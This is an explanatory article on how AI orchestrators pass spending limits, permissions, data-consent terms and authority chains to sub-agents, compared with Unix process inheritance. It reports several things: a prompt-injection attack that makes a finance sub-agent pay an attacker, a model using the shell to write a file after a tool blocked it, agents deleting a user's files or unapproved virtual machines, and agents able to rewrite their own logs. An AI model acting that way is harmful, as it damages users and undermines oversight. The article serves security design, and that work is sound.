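# How AI agents pass budgets, permissions, data-consent terms and chains of authorisation to their sub-agents

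## What does an orchestrator pass to a sub-agent?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model uses tools to work towards a goal, and many agents now give parts of their work to other agents. The first agent can pass limits along with the work: how much money the second may spend, which actions it may take, what it may do with the user's personal data, and on whose authority it acts. Engineers can write these limits as ordinary sentences, machine-readable fields, or credentials that other software checks. If they leave the limits out, the second agent works with whatever access it has. This area borrows ideas from operating-system security, where programs have long started other programs, and from the web standards that let an app act on a person's account.

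### Agents, tool calls and handoffs

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". In each turn of the loop, the surrounding software gives the model a list of tools with a description of each. The model can respond with a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that names a tool and its inputs, such as a flight search with two cities and a date. The software runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model then produces another tool call or a final answer.

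The model only outputs a request, and the surrounding software sends it to the airline's computer. Ordinary code can therefore inspect the request and refuse it before it takes effect. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, builds its whole analysis around this checkpoint. It covers reading data as well as writing it, since looking up private data needs permission too.

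A tool can also be another agent. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* includes a refund agent and a research agent among its examples. An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task and gives the parts to other agents. A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts or instructs to do part of its task, and it may start sub-agents of its own. A handoff, or hop, is a step at which a task passes from one agent to the next. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* uses "handoff" only when a specialist agent takes over the conversation with the user, not when a manager agent calls specialists as tools and remains responsible for the reply. Here the word covers both arrangements, because limits can be lost in either.

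Developers split work among agents largely for capacity. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so Anthropic's sub-agents each search with their own window and return a condensed result to the lead agent. In Anthropic's internal tests of 2025 models, a Claude Opus 4 lead with Claude Sonnet 4 sub-agents outperformed a single Opus 4 by 90.2% on research questions. Anthropic attributes much of the gain to using more tokens, the fragments in which models process text. Its multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, and developers usually pay by the token. OpenAI advises developers to start with one agent and add specialists only for a material gain, such as keeping capabilities or policies separate. Splitting work can also improve security if developers restrict each agent's access to what its smaller job requires.

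### Ana's trip

One invented example is used throughout. Ana asks an orchestrator to book a work trip. The orchestrator may read her calendar and search for and book travel, but it must ask her before making any non-refundable purchase. It may spend up to $1,500 and 400,000 model tokens. It may give her passport number only to the carrier. It starts a flight agent and a hotel agent, and the flight agent starts a price-check agent to compare fares.

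Surapani and colleagues propose a scheme in which authority in a case like this passes through five layers: the user, the operator (the company that runs the travel assistant), the orchestrator, the sub-agents, and the tools, such as the airline's booking service. The operator's policy may forbid something that Ana requests. All five count as principals. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, define a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and hence "the unit of accountability". Ana is a principal to the airline because the airline can recognise her account. In practice, the flight agent is one only if the airline can tell it apart from Ana.

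A credential is anything a principal presents to prove its identity or rights, such as a password or a key. A token is a credential made of signed data that is sent with a request and specifies who may do what. It is unrelated to the tokens that language models process. The issuer uses a secret key to compute a digital signature from the data, and others can check the signature with a matching public key. The check fails if anyone changes the data, even by one character, so a sub-agent cannot raise its spending limit by editing its token.

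Least privilege is the principle that each user or program should have the minimum access its task requires. The *least privilege* entry from NIST, the US standards institute, also covers processes that act on behalf of users, which fits sub-agents well enough. Ambient authority, which conflicts with this principle, is access that a program has because of where it runs or which user it runs as, without presenting a grant for the particular action. For example, a program that runs under Ana's login can open every file that Ana can open, even if its task doesn't require it.

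In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) compared access control lists, which record the principals that may use each object, with capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets for a named object. They concluded that list-based systems cannot give a newly started process only the authority it needs. A newly started process is the closest equivalent to a sub-agent in computing before language models.

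The last term is *reference monitor*, which means code outside the model that checks every action before it runs and that the model cannot bypass. A reference monitor must also resist tampering and be simple enough for people to test thoroughly. In Ana's case, it might be a gateway that every purchase request has to pass through.

### Three ways to pass a limit

Suppose the orchestrator allots $900 of Ana's $1,500 to the flight agent. It could write "keep the flight under $900" in the flight agent's prompt. It could send a structured message with a field such as `max_spend_usd: 900`, which the flight agent's model reads. Or it could obtain a payment credential that the payment service will not honour above $900, or register a $900 limit as a policy with the purchase gateway.

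Orchestrators can use prose to express preferences that no structured field covers, such as "avoid early departures unless it saves a hotel night". They also use it to explain the task. Anthropic's lead agent gives each sub-agent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and the boundaries of its task. When the lead agent sent shorter instructions, such as "research the semiconductor shortage", one sub-agent looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic also used prose to limit effort. Early versions started 50 sub-agents for simple queries, so its engineers added scaling rules to the prompts, such as using one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls for simple fact-finding. A limit written in prose holds only when the model follows it. Prose can also be ambiguous. South, Marro and colleagues (2025) note in *Authenticated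 Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* that a phrase like "sensitive data" can mean different things in different contexts.

A structured field removes most of the ambiguity. Software can copy the number 900 from one message to the next without a model restating it, and can log it for later comparison. But if only a model reads the field, it is still just text in a context window, alongside web pages and emails, and the model can overlook it as it could any sentence. The field becomes a control only when a program that can refuse the purchase reads it.

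South and colleagues illustrate the difference with travel booking. A user could put her card details in the prompt and tell the agent to keep to a budget, but the limit would then depend on the model being reliable and resisting attack. They prefer to have the booking service store the card and enforce an explicit spending limit. If the flight agent then misreads $900 as $9,000, or a web page contains planted text telling it to buy business class (prompt injection), the charge still fails. Surapani and colleagues grant that training makes models propose fewer unauthorised actions, and they consider this a useful first filter. They object to relying on it alone because the model's compliance is probabilistic and leaves no evidence of a policy decision for an auditor to examine. Of the three methods, only the check by outside code enforces the limit when the model ignores or misreads it.

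Outside checks are limited because code can compare only information that it can see and that somebody has put into comparable form. A price is easy to check, and so is whether a fare is refundable if the airline's reply includes the fare conditions, but a condition such as "for work" is hard to test at all. South and colleagues accept that structured permissions suit resources, which people can list, better than open-ended tasks. They also accept that the policies grow long and need rewriting for each new system. They propose that the user write a sentence, a model translate it into structured rules, and the user review the rules before they take effect. This moves some of the risk to the translation step, which they leave for future work to test.

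An orchestrator can use more than one method. If the prompt includes the $900 limit, the flight agent can avoid wasting model tokens on fares it cannot buy, and the payment service can enforce the same limit if the agent makes a mistake.

### The delegation record

A delegation record collects the machine-readable limits that go with a task. The flight agent's might look like this:

```
DELEGATION RECORD: flight agent (invented example)

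chain:     Ana > orchestrator > flight agent
task:      return flight Madrid-Oslo, 9 to 12 November 2026
may:       search flights; book one return flight;
           start sub-agents for search only
ask Ana:   before any non-refundable purchase
budget:    $900 and 150,000 model tokens
consent:   passport number, to the carrier only,
           to issue this ticket
expires:   16 October 2026, 18:00 UTC,
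           or when the carrier issues the ticket
```

The chain line is the delegation chain, the ordered list of principals through which authority passed. The airline can learn from it that an agent is acting and that the authority began with Ana.

*What* covers the task, the permissions and the duty to ask. The orchestrator deliberately withholds calendar access. It has already read the calendar and sends only the dates, so the flight agent can do its job without seeing Ana's other appointments.

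The budget line sets *how much* a sub-agent can spend. The orchestrator gives the hotel agent $500 and another 150,000 model tokens, and keeps $100 and 100,000 tokens for itself. The three shares add up to what Ana allowed.

*For what purpose* needs its own line because a permitted recipient can still use data in a way Ana never agreed to. The carrier may use her passport number to issue this ticket, but not to enrol her in a loyalty scheme.

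*Until when* has two parts, a date and an event. With only a date, the flight agent could finish the job on Monday and still have permission to book until Friday. Surapani and colleagues call it "authorization decay" when a token stays valid after its task ends.

No standard form for such a record is in general use. The closest match in Surapani and colleagues is an "authorization envelope", which limits the operations, objects, recipients, time window and number of further delegations. South and colleagues describe a delegation token that the user signs. It refers to the identities of the user and the agent, and can include a summary of the goal, limits on scope, an expiry time and an address for audit logs. Neither description gives a budget its own field. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) were still asking the public how to handle delegation when an agent acts "on behalf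 of" someone, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from NIST's cybersecurity centre. The centre's project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, gives the status as "Soliciting Comments".

### The bare handoff

Suppose the orchestrator sends the flight agent only the instruction "find Ana a flight" and starts it logged in to the airline's site as Ana.

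| Question | With the delegation record | With four words and Ana's login |
|---|---|---|
| Who is acting? | The flight agent, for the orchestrator, for Ana | Ana, as far as the airline can tell |
| What may it do? | Search, book one return flight, ask before a non-refundable purchase | Anything her account allows, including cancelling her other trips |
| How much may it use? | $900 and 150,000 model tokens | Whatever her saved card will bear, and no stated number of model tokens |
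| For what purpose? | Her passport number goes to the carrier, for this ticket | No stated purpose, and the number is there to read in her profile |
| Until when? | 16 October, or when the carrier issues the ticket | Until the session ends |

The instruction is also unclear, since "find" could mean listing options or buying a seat. If the flight agent buys a non-refundable fare, it has not broken any rule it received, because the orchestrator did not pass on Ana's rule. When the flight agent starts the price-check agent in the same way, it also passes on her login, even though anyone can look up the fares being compared.

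According to an O'Reilly article, the next agent at each hop usually either reuses the original token and has too much power, or has no token and nobody can track it. The article calls the resulting access "ghost permissions". In its example, a finance assistant with access to customer transactions asks a summarising agent for a summary, and the summarising agent works with customer records that no policy allowed it to access. The article's author is developing a delegation protocol and so has a stake in this diagnosis, but Surapani and colleagues describe much the same failure, in which the final service can authenticate the caller but cannot connect the action with what the user authorised.

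They also describe how an attacker could exploit an orchestrator that leaves out the limits a user has set. A user lets an orchestrator summarise the invoices in an inbox, where an attacker has planted a payment request in one message. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the user had allowed only reading. The payment tool then receives a valid credential and makes the payment.

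Not every handoff needs a full record. South and colleagues note that an agent that only searches the web may need no authorization at all, and the price-check agent could work well from a one-line instruction if it had no login and could reach only public fares. The bare handoff is dangerous in Ana's case because a login comes with it.

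## What do sub-agents inherit when nothing is specified?

When nobody sets limits for a sub-agent, it usually begins with the same access as its parent, the agent that started it. Researchers found this in the three coding agents they tested for it, and two open-source agent systems document it as their default. But a sub-agent may not inherit every kind of access. For example, it can receive all of its parent's file permissions but none of the parent's conversation.

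### Credentials, tools, history and files

Coding agents often keep keys and passwords in environment variables, which are named values that a program receives when it starts and normally passes to any program it starts. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) audited coding agents as if they were operating systems and reported that every sub-agent and tool process inherits credentials stored in environment variables or configuration files. The parent doesn't have to send them. If Ana's airline password is in the orchestrator's environment variables, the price-check agent has it too, even if its prompt contains no mention of an account.

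A tool list determines which calls a child's model can make. Even a short list can allow a lot if it includes a shell tool, which many coding agents have and which runs any command the user could type. Li and colleagues asked Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, to write a file outside the folder it was supposed to work in. In all five runs with a real model, the model wrote the file through the shell, and in four of them it did so after the file-writing tool had blocked the write. Removing the file-writing tool from a child's list therefore restricts the child very little if the shell remains.

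Conversation history mostly carries private data. If the orchestrator reads Ana's calendar and then passes its whole history to the flight agent, the flight agent can read about her medical appointment even though it has no calendar tool. History can also carry a kind of authority. If Ana answered "yes, book it" to an earlier question about a hotel, a sub-agent that reads the exchange may take it as approval for a flight.

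In the agents that Li and colleagues tested, notes that an agent saved to its memory file reappeared in the model's input in the next session, and notes in the user-level file loaded in every project. The researchers found no way to restrict which notes a particular sub-agent could read.

Files and environment variables can hold both private data and credentials, so the categories overlap. Under all three agents, one process could read the environment variables of another process belonging to the same user, including secrets such as API keys (the passwords that programs use for online services). When Li and colleagues asked a real model to read such a secret, it printed the value in all five runs in OpenAI's Codex CLI and four of five in Anthropic's Claude Code, but masked it every time in Gemini CLI. They attribute the difference to the model's behaviour, since none of the agents prevented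 the read.

### Forty-five runs

Li and colleagues also tested directly whether a sub-agent gets less authority than its parent. They used Claude Code 2.1.289, Codex CLI 0.160.0 and Gemini CLI 0.62.0, three command-line agents that read and edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. Each run used a fresh container, an isolated environment on the test machine, with no internet access. They ran each agent in three permission modes, which they call default, edits and bypass.

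The test involved writing a file outside the workspace, the project folder where the agent is meant to work. In default and edits modes, Codex CLI relies on a sandbox enforced by the operating system, while Claude Code relies on a prompt for user approval. In bypass mode, a shell command could write outside the workspace under all three agents.

For the sub-agent test, the researchers replaced the model with a script that issued the agent's own tool calls, because a real model might decline to write the file out of caution. With a script, the outcome depends only on whether the software around the model blocks the call. The researchers ran each of the nine combinations of agent and mode five times. In all 45 runs, the sub-agent could write outside the workspace if and only if its parent could.

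In these tests, each sub-agent had the same permissions as its parent, as determined by the mode the user chose. This is partly reassuring because an agent could not escape the sandbox by starting a sub-agent, but it also means that no sub-agent had fewer permissions than its parent.

The finding may not generalise far, because the test covered only one permission in particular versions of three products, all running unattended. The five repetitions add little evidence, because scripted runs are deterministic. The test also doesn't measure how often a sub-agent with a real model would use the access it inherits. It does establish where the limit came from in these versions, which documentation often leaves unclear.

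### How the rules differ between products

No shared default exists for products to follow. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, studied the source code of eleven coding agents in their July 2026 releases, about four million lines in all. They use "harness" for everything in an agent except the model. None of the eleven runs on a general-purpose agent framework such as LangChain or AutoGen, so each team writes its own code for starting a child and its own rules about what the child gets. Some avoid the question. Aider has no sub-agents by design, and neither does Mini-SWE-Agent, a research system of roughly 100 lines. At the other extreme, Claude Code's sub-agents can start further sub-agents. (For Claude Code, Barbaste and colleagues worked from a circulated snapshot of the source.)

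Two open-source systems spell out their rules in detail. ZeroClaw is an agent runtime written in Rust, and its developers publish the code that starts a sub-agent and explain their reasons in the comments. OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* describes the rules of a gateway that connects agents to several messaging channels.

| Default for a new child | ZeroClaw | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
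| Permissions | The parent's security policy, unchanged | The parent's tool policy and sandbox, with fewer tools at greater depth |
| Memory | The parent's own memory and any other agents' memories that the parent may read | Whatever memory the conversation at the top of the chain may use, after a check of every parent in between |
| Usage limits | Shared with the parent | A separate allowance of running children for each agent that starts them |
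| Identity | The parent's, with a run number in the logs | The agent's, with a session key for each child |

A ZeroClaw caller who wants a narrower child can supply a different policy or a shorter list of memories. The code compares the new policy with the parent's and refuses to start the child if the new policy allows anything extra. One of the project's automated tests adds a folder called `/secrets` to the child's permitted folders, and passes only if the code rejects the request with an error that names the folder. But a child that needs almost nothing gets all of its parent's permissions unless somebody writes a narrower policy for it. Even if the caller supplies an empty list of memories, the child can still read the parent's own memory.

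ZeroClaw limits how many actions an agent can take per hour and how much it can spend per day. In an earlier version of the code, a sub-agent with a custom policy got a fresh counter, so an agent that had used up its allowance could have continued through its sub-agents. The sub-agent now shares its parent's counter.

In OpenClaw, a child's tools depend on its depth in the chain. The main agent is at depth 0, and by default sub-agents can start others down to depth 5. Only agents above the last level get the four tools for starting children and inspecting their work. Each agent can have up to five active children by default. These two limits alone would allow 3,905 active sub-agents under one main agent, though an operator can lower both.

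A sub-agent's depth does not limit its credentials. OpenClaw looks up a sub-agent's credentials by the identity of the agent it runs as, then adds a set of shared logins as a fallback, and no setting can stop an agent from using them. A sub-agent at depth 5 cannot start a helper, but it can still use every shared login. The depth restriction limits runaway delegation but does little to enforce least privilege.

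OpenClaw gives sub-agents credentials freely but is stricter about memory. A child that runs as a different agent inherits access to private memory only if the owner started it from the owner's direct chat. A child started from a group conversation gets no access. A user who knows only that OpenClaw's sub-agents "inherit permissions" would not guess either rule.

### The Codex deletion of July 2026

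On 10 July 2026, the AI investor Matt Shumer posted that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had "just accidentally deleted almost ALL of my Mac's files". According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, he was using Codex in Ultra, a high-autonomy mode, for a cleanup task. A sub-agent assigned to review work reportedly got the value of the environment variable `HOME` wrong and ran a command that deleted his home directory, which holds a user's personal files. Shumer stopped it, but most of the files were already gone.

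Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team at OpenAI, explained the cause in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026). OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" of unexpected deletions. Most commonly, the user had enabled full access and was running Codex without its sandbox and without auto review, a check that rejects high-risk actions. The model tried to point `HOME`, the variable programs use to find a user's files, to a temporary directory, then deleted the real home directory by mistake. Changing `HOME` is a reasonable way to work without touching the user's files, but if the change fails or applies to only one command, a later cleanup can remove the originals.

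Sottiaux described a pattern across several reports and attributed the error to "the model", without mentioning a sub-agent. The claim that a sub-agent ran the command in Shumer's case rests on the database's summary, which is hedged. The access matters more than which agent used it. A reviewer mostly needs to read, and if the harness had given a reviewing sub-agent read access to the project and write access to one temporary folder, the same mistaken command would have failed. Codex CLI's sandbox, which Li and colleagues found to hold in default and edits modes, restricts access in a similar way, though it applies to both parent and sub-agent.

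In the part of OpenAI's statement that Slashdot quoted, Sottiaux did not blame users for choosing full access, and wrote that even in that mode the deletions were "not how we want the system to behave". He promised an updated developer message (instructions that the model reads), more guidance towards safer permission modes, and additional safeguards in the harness. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* added that OpenAI considered such deletions extremely rare. A news digest of 20 August, Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), relayed a report that Codex now verifies the target of a deletion command before running it. Such a check can still work when the model misreads its instructions.

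OpenAI had also documented an internal case in which an agent's access was broader than the user's permission. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports that a user approved the removal of three named virtual machines. The agent couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking and force-deleted workspaces that may have held unsaved work. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes a similar loss, involving another vendor's agent, to a "variable collision".

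### The case for inheriting

In ZeroClaw, sub-agents inherit their parent's permissions by design. The developers treat an unchanged copy as the common case and narrowing as an option for "power-users". An agent can start a sub-agent by calling a tool, and a scheduler can start one for a timed job. Both use the same code, so permissions and log entries follow the same pattern. A simple rule is also easier to test than one that varies with the task.

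The child also serves the same user. Ana has already trusted the orchestrator with her login, and the flight agent often runs the same or a similar model. If that model might misuse the login, the orchestrator could do so itself. On this view, splitting a task is like a program calling one of its own functions, and the boundary to guard is the one around the whole system. Inheritance at least meets the condition that the child should never have more authority than the parent.

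Tight limits can also stop sub-agents from doing useful work. To narrow a child's access correctly, the parent has to predict what the task will need, but agents are most useful on tasks whose steps nobody can list in advance. Suppose the flight agent finds that flying a day earlier would save $300. Without calendar access, it cannot tell whether Ana is free, so it must go back to the orchestrator or give up the saving. OpenClaw, a working product, has the same trade-off in its memory rules. If a parent's session resets, its existing children lose their inherited memory access, and the user has to start them again even when the reset had nothing to do with their work.

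Developers can avoid the prediction problem by giving the child broad access and having another model review each action, but the reviewer may reject harmless actions and use many tokens. Li and colleagues tested this approach with harmless actions. Codex CLI's reviewer approved all 30, and Claude Code's monitor approved 14 of the 15 that reached it, rejecting one on a test file as irreversible destruction. Claude Code's monitor used between 30,000 and 180,000 input tokens for each action it examined, while Codex CLI's reviewer used about 6,000. At 180,000 tokens, a single check would exceed the flight agent's whole allowance of 150,000.

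The argument from shared trust is strong when a child does the same kind of work as its parent on the same material, but much weaker when the child reads things the parent never sees. The price-check agent, for example, visits web pages written by strangers, any of which could contain planted instructions. Even if none do, each additional agent interprets the task afresh and can make its own mistakes. A user may reasonably accept that risk from one orchestrator whose work she can follow, but not from a dozen children she never sees.

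### The costs in attribution, containment and revocation

Inheritance makes it harder to tell which agent did something. A ZeroClaw child has the same identifier as its parent and no separate entry in the table of agents. The developers distinguish the two by a run number in the logs, which works for someone who has those logs, but to an outside service such as Ana's airline, both appear as one account.

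Logs also help only if they are reliable. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their own session records in bypass mode. They also looked at the label identifying which agent wrote a report to the parent model. Claude Code and Gemini CLI altered or enclosed a sub-agent's text so that it couldn't imitate the label, but in Codex CLI a false sender line was indistinguishable from a real one. Li and colleagues didn't test whether this misled the parent model.

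When sub-agents inherit all of their parent's access, a mistake in the smallest subtask can do as much damage as a mistake in the main task. The parent may have needed write access to a whole disk for one step, or a payment login for one purchase, but every child it starts can use that access for as long as the child runs. A child that only has to compare prices for a trip can therefore do as much damage as the agent in charge of the whole trip.

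Access shared by several agents is hard to revoke for just one of them. If the hotel agent misbehaves while using Ana's login, she can change her password, but this also locks out the flight agent halfway through a booking. Permissions copied at the start can also be hard to revoke. An OpenClaw child keeps a snapshot of the tool rules that applied to the person whose message started it. If the operator later tightens that person's rules, the child follows the old ones until it receives a new outside message, although changes to the global and sub-agent rules still apply.

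The alternative is to stop the agent altogether, but that doesn't always work either. In tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Code's stop tool reported success and removed a background task from its list while the process kept running. Codex CLI stopped the right process, and Gemini CLI had no stop tool. OpenClaw passes a cancellation down to all of an agent's descendants. It can also revoke a child's memory access without stopping anything, because it rechecks the chain of parents when the child next uses a protected memory tool and refuses access if any of those parents has been reset or removed.

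## How far does the comparison with operating-system processes hold?

Decades before language models existed, operating-system designers had to decide what a running program, or process, should pass on to another process it starts. The kernel, the core of the operating system, determines what the new process can reach. Li and colleagues used the comparison between agents and processes to audit coding agents. Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, builds an agent runtime around it, and Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, use it to work out which defences agents should adopt. A Unix process starts with access that is closer to full than to minimal, though such comparisons can suggest otherwise.

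### From fork to exec

On Linux and other Unix-like systems, a shell usually starts a program in two steps. The shell calls `fork` to create a duplicate of itself. The duplicate then calls `exec` to load a different program into its own process. Both are system calls, which are requests to the kernel in a fixed format.

The Linux manual's *fork(2)* page describes the child as "an exact duplicate of the parent process" apart from a list of exceptions. Most of these are administrative details: the child has its own process number, its count of processor time restarts at zero, and it does not inherit the parent's timers. User identity is not on the list, so a child of Ana's shell also runs as Ana and can open every file she can.

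The child also receives copies of the parent's file descriptors, the numbers a process uses to refer to files and connections it has already opened. The parent's descriptor and the child's copy refer to the same open file, so if the parent has read the first half, the child continues from the middle. The kernel checks permission when a process opens a file, not at each read. A child can therefore keep reading through an inherited descriptor even if it no longer has permission to open the file.

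The second step clears the memory but leaves most of the access in place. According to the Linux Programmer's Manual's *EXECVE(2)*, the real user ID doesn't change, and file descriptors stay open unless the programmer has marked them to close. The newer edition that Ubuntu distributes has the same default for descriptors. The caller can choose which environment variables to pass, and the manual's own example passes none. However, the Linux manual's *exec(3p)* also lists shorter forms of the call that have no environment argument and use the calling process's environment, so passing less takes extra work.

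| | After `fork` | After `exec` | Closest equivalent for a sub-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| User identity | Same as the parent's | Same, with one exception described below | The login it acts under |
| Memory | A copy | Replaced | Conversation history |
| Open files | Shared with the parent | Still open unless marked to close | Sessions that are already logged in |
| Environment | A copy | The caller's choice, or the parent's | API keys in environment variables |
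| Resource limits | A copy | Kept | Spending and token limits |

A sub-agent with an empty context window and its parent's logins resembles a process after `fork` and `exec`, which has new memory but keeps its parent's access. A sub-agent that also receives the whole conversation is more like a process after `fork` alone. In both cases inheritance is implicit by default, much as Li and colleagues found in coding agents.

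The exception in the table is the set-user-ID program, which runs with the authority of the file's owner instead of the caller's. The password-changing program, for example, usually runs as the administrator so that ordinary users can change their own passwords without being able to edit the password file directly. A Unix child process can therefore have more authority than its parent. The same is true of a finance sub-agent that has its own bank credentials and is called by an orchestrator with no access to the bank. A process can prevent this gain in authority for itself and its descendants by setting the `no_new_privs` attribute, which makes the kernel ignore set-user-ID markings.

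### Restrictions that pass to every descendant

Linux has several ways to give a child process less authority than its parent. One is to divide the administrator's power into separate units called capabilities. For example, `CAP_SYS_RESOURCE` allows a process to raise its own resource limits. A Linux capability covers a type of action and does not refer to a particular object, so it differs from the unforgeable tickets, also called capabilities, that Miller, Yee and Shapiro discussed.

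A process has several sets of capabilities, and a child gets copies of them at `fork`. At `exec`, the kernel calculates which ones the new program may use:

```
new permitted set =
      (process's inheritable set AND file's inheritable set)
   OR (file's permitted set AND process's bounding set)
   OR  process's ambient set
```

AND keeps the capabilities that appear in both sets, and OR combines the results. Most program files have no capabilities attached, so the first two lines usually add nothing, and the new program keeps only the capabilities that somebody deliberately placed in the ambient set. But when a process runs as the administrator, the kernel treats the file as if it listed every capability, so the bounding set becomes the main limit. Once a process removes a capability from its bounding set, neither that process nor its descendants can put it back.

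A second mechanism, seccomp, filters system calls. A process gives the kernel a set of rules, and the kernel applies them to every later call. The rules might allow reading and writing but block new network connections. Children inherit the filter, which survives `exec` and cannot be removed. A child can add another filter, but the kernel applies the strictest result from all of them, so an extra filter can only restrict the child further.

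An ordinary process must set `no_new_privs` before it can install a filter. Without that rule, an attacker could install a filter that makes the call for giving up administrator rights return success without doing anything, then start a set-user-ID program that relies on that call. The program would keep its administrator rights while running code written to run without them. Agent developers could face a similar problem if they silently block one action of a sub-agent that has its own credentials, because its later steps may depend on that action having worked.

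### Copied limits and shared limits

The Linux manual's *getrlimit(2)* covers limits on processor time, memory, open files and other resources. Each limit has a soft value, which the kernel enforces, and a hard value, which caps the soft one. An ordinary process can lower its hard value but cannot raise it again. As GNU's *Limiting Resource Usage* explains, each process starts with its parent's values.

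Most of these limits apply to each process separately, so total use can grow as processes start children, even though no child's limit exceeds its parent's. Suppose a process with a limit of 60 seconds of processor time starts nine children. Each child gets the same limit and a counter at zero, so the ten processes can use 600 seconds between them. (The limit on the number of processes is different, because the kernel counts all the processes that belong to the user.) If a travel platform copied Ana's $1,500 limit to the flight, hotel and price-check agents, they and the orchestrator could spend $6,000 without any agent exceeding its limit. ZeroClaw's earlier code had a similar flaw because it gave some sub-agents a fresh counter.

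A control group, by contrast, caps the combined use of a set of processes. A child starts in its parent's group, so a process cannot gain memory or processor time by starting more children. A group can also cap the number of processes in it, and `fork` fails once the group reaches that number. Groups can contain other groups, and an outer group's cap still applies even if an inner group has a higher one. The Linux kernel documentation describes these rules under headings such as "Top-down Constraint" and "Delegation Containment".

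Ana needs a limit on the total that all the agents spend together, and control groups still don't quite provide one. They mostly cap resources that become available again, such as memory, which a process frees when it exits, or a share of processor time in each short period. Dollars and model tokens are gone once an agent has spent them. Unix can limit the total processor seconds a process uses, but each child process gets its own copy of that limit instead of sharing one with its parent.

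### Systems in which a child starts with nothing

KeyKOS, an operating system that Norman Hardy described in 1985, limited processor use with a tree of "meters". A process needed a key to a meter before it could run, and running drew down that meter and those above it. Each meter therefore limited the total processor time used by all the processes below it.

Processes needed keys for everything else too. A key both identified an object and gave its holder the right to use it, so a process without a key to a file could not even name the file in a request. A new process had only the keys its creator supplied, and there was no user identity to give it further access. People sometimes attribute this kind of explicit granting to Unix.

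Watson, Anderson, Laurie and Kennaway brought part of this approach to Unix in 2010 with Capsicum, which they built for FreeBSD. A Capsicum program opens the files it needs and then enters "capability mode". The kernel then stops it from opening files by their ordinary path names, so it has to work through descriptors it already has or that another process sends it. The program can also restrict a descriptor's rights, for instance to reading only. Its children also start in capability mode and cannot leave it.

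If Ana's travel assistant worked like this, the price-check agent would start with only a connection to a public fare search, so nobody would have to remember to withhold her calendar. However, the orchestrator would have to predict what each child agent will need.

### Hardy's compiler

Hardy also made the best-known argument for capability systems. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), he described a Fortran compiler on a commercial computer shared by many customers. The operators had given the compiler permission to write to a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The same directory contained the company's billing file. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one named the billing file. The operating system checked the compiler's permissions, which allowed the write, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

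Nothing had malfunctioned. The compiler had the right to change the billing file, although the customer did not. But the compiler both recorded statistics for the operators and wrote debugging output for the customer, and the system could not determine from a file name alone whose authority should apply.

Hardy proposed that the customer supply a capability to the output file instead of its name. Unix users do something similar when they redirect a program's output. If Ana types `compiler > notes.txt`, her shell opens the file under her identity and the compiler inherits the open file descriptor. If she isn't allowed to write to that file, the command fails before the compiler runs.

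An agent can easily become a confused deputy. Suppose Ana's employer provides one booking agent for all its staff, and the agent uses a company login that can read every booking. Her colleague Ben gives the agent Ana's booking number and asks for the itinerary. The airline checks the company login, finds that it covers the booking and returns the itinerary, which the agent forwards to Ben. The invoice attack that Surapani and colleagues describe works the same way, with the finance sub-agent using its access to carry out a request in the attacker's email.

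Pirch and colleagues tested a similar case on four open-source agent runtimes that several people could message. One user gave the agent a secret and another asked for it. All four runtimes disclosed it when they ran on Qwen3.5, an open-weight model. With GPT-5.5, OpenClaw still disclosed the secret, while IronClaw, a runtime built with security as a priority, returned a redacted version. The redaction came from the model, since IronClaw's software had already let it read the secret.

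Capabilities help less with agents than with compilers. The compiler's code determined which output went to which file. A model that has both the company login and a narrower credential for Ben has to choose between them at each call, and text in its context can influence that choice. It would be safer for the surrounding software to choose the credential based on who sent the request, and to give the model no access to the company login.

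### Telescript's permits

In the 1990s, the company General Magic designed Telescript, a programming language in which limits travelled with the program. A Telescript agent could pause on one computer, move across a network with its data, and resume on another, perhaps to buy theatre tickets at a seller's site. These agents were ordinary programs that did not use language models.

Each agent carried an authority, which identified the person or organisation it represented, and a permit. The permit determined which instructions the agent could use, including whether it could create other agents, and how much it could consume of resources such as lifetime, size and computation. An agent could inspect its permit but not enlarge it.

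Telescript already had much of Ana's delegation record: an identity, permissions, a budget and an expiry. It mainly lacked consent terms for personal data. The design relied on every participating computer running a Telescript engine that enforced the permits. AT&T built a network service on the language and closed it in 1996, as the web was growing quickly. The service's commercial failure is poor evidence about how well the permits worked.

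### Agent libOS

Zhang's *Agent libOS*, a layer of Python software between a model and its tools, is a more direct attempt to run agents as processes. Each agent has a process number, a status, a working directory, its own view of stored memory, a message queue and a record of its children. Zhang adds several controls that ordinary Unix processes lack or have only in a looser form.

The first is a capability set in the KeyKOS sense. Each capability covers particular rights over a particular resource, and may include an expiry time, a maximum number of uses and a record of who delegated it. A separate document, the Task Authority Manifest, limits what the agent may do in the current task. An action requires both a capability and the manifest's permission, so if the flight agent has a general capability for the airline's booking service but its manifest permits only searches, it cannot book.

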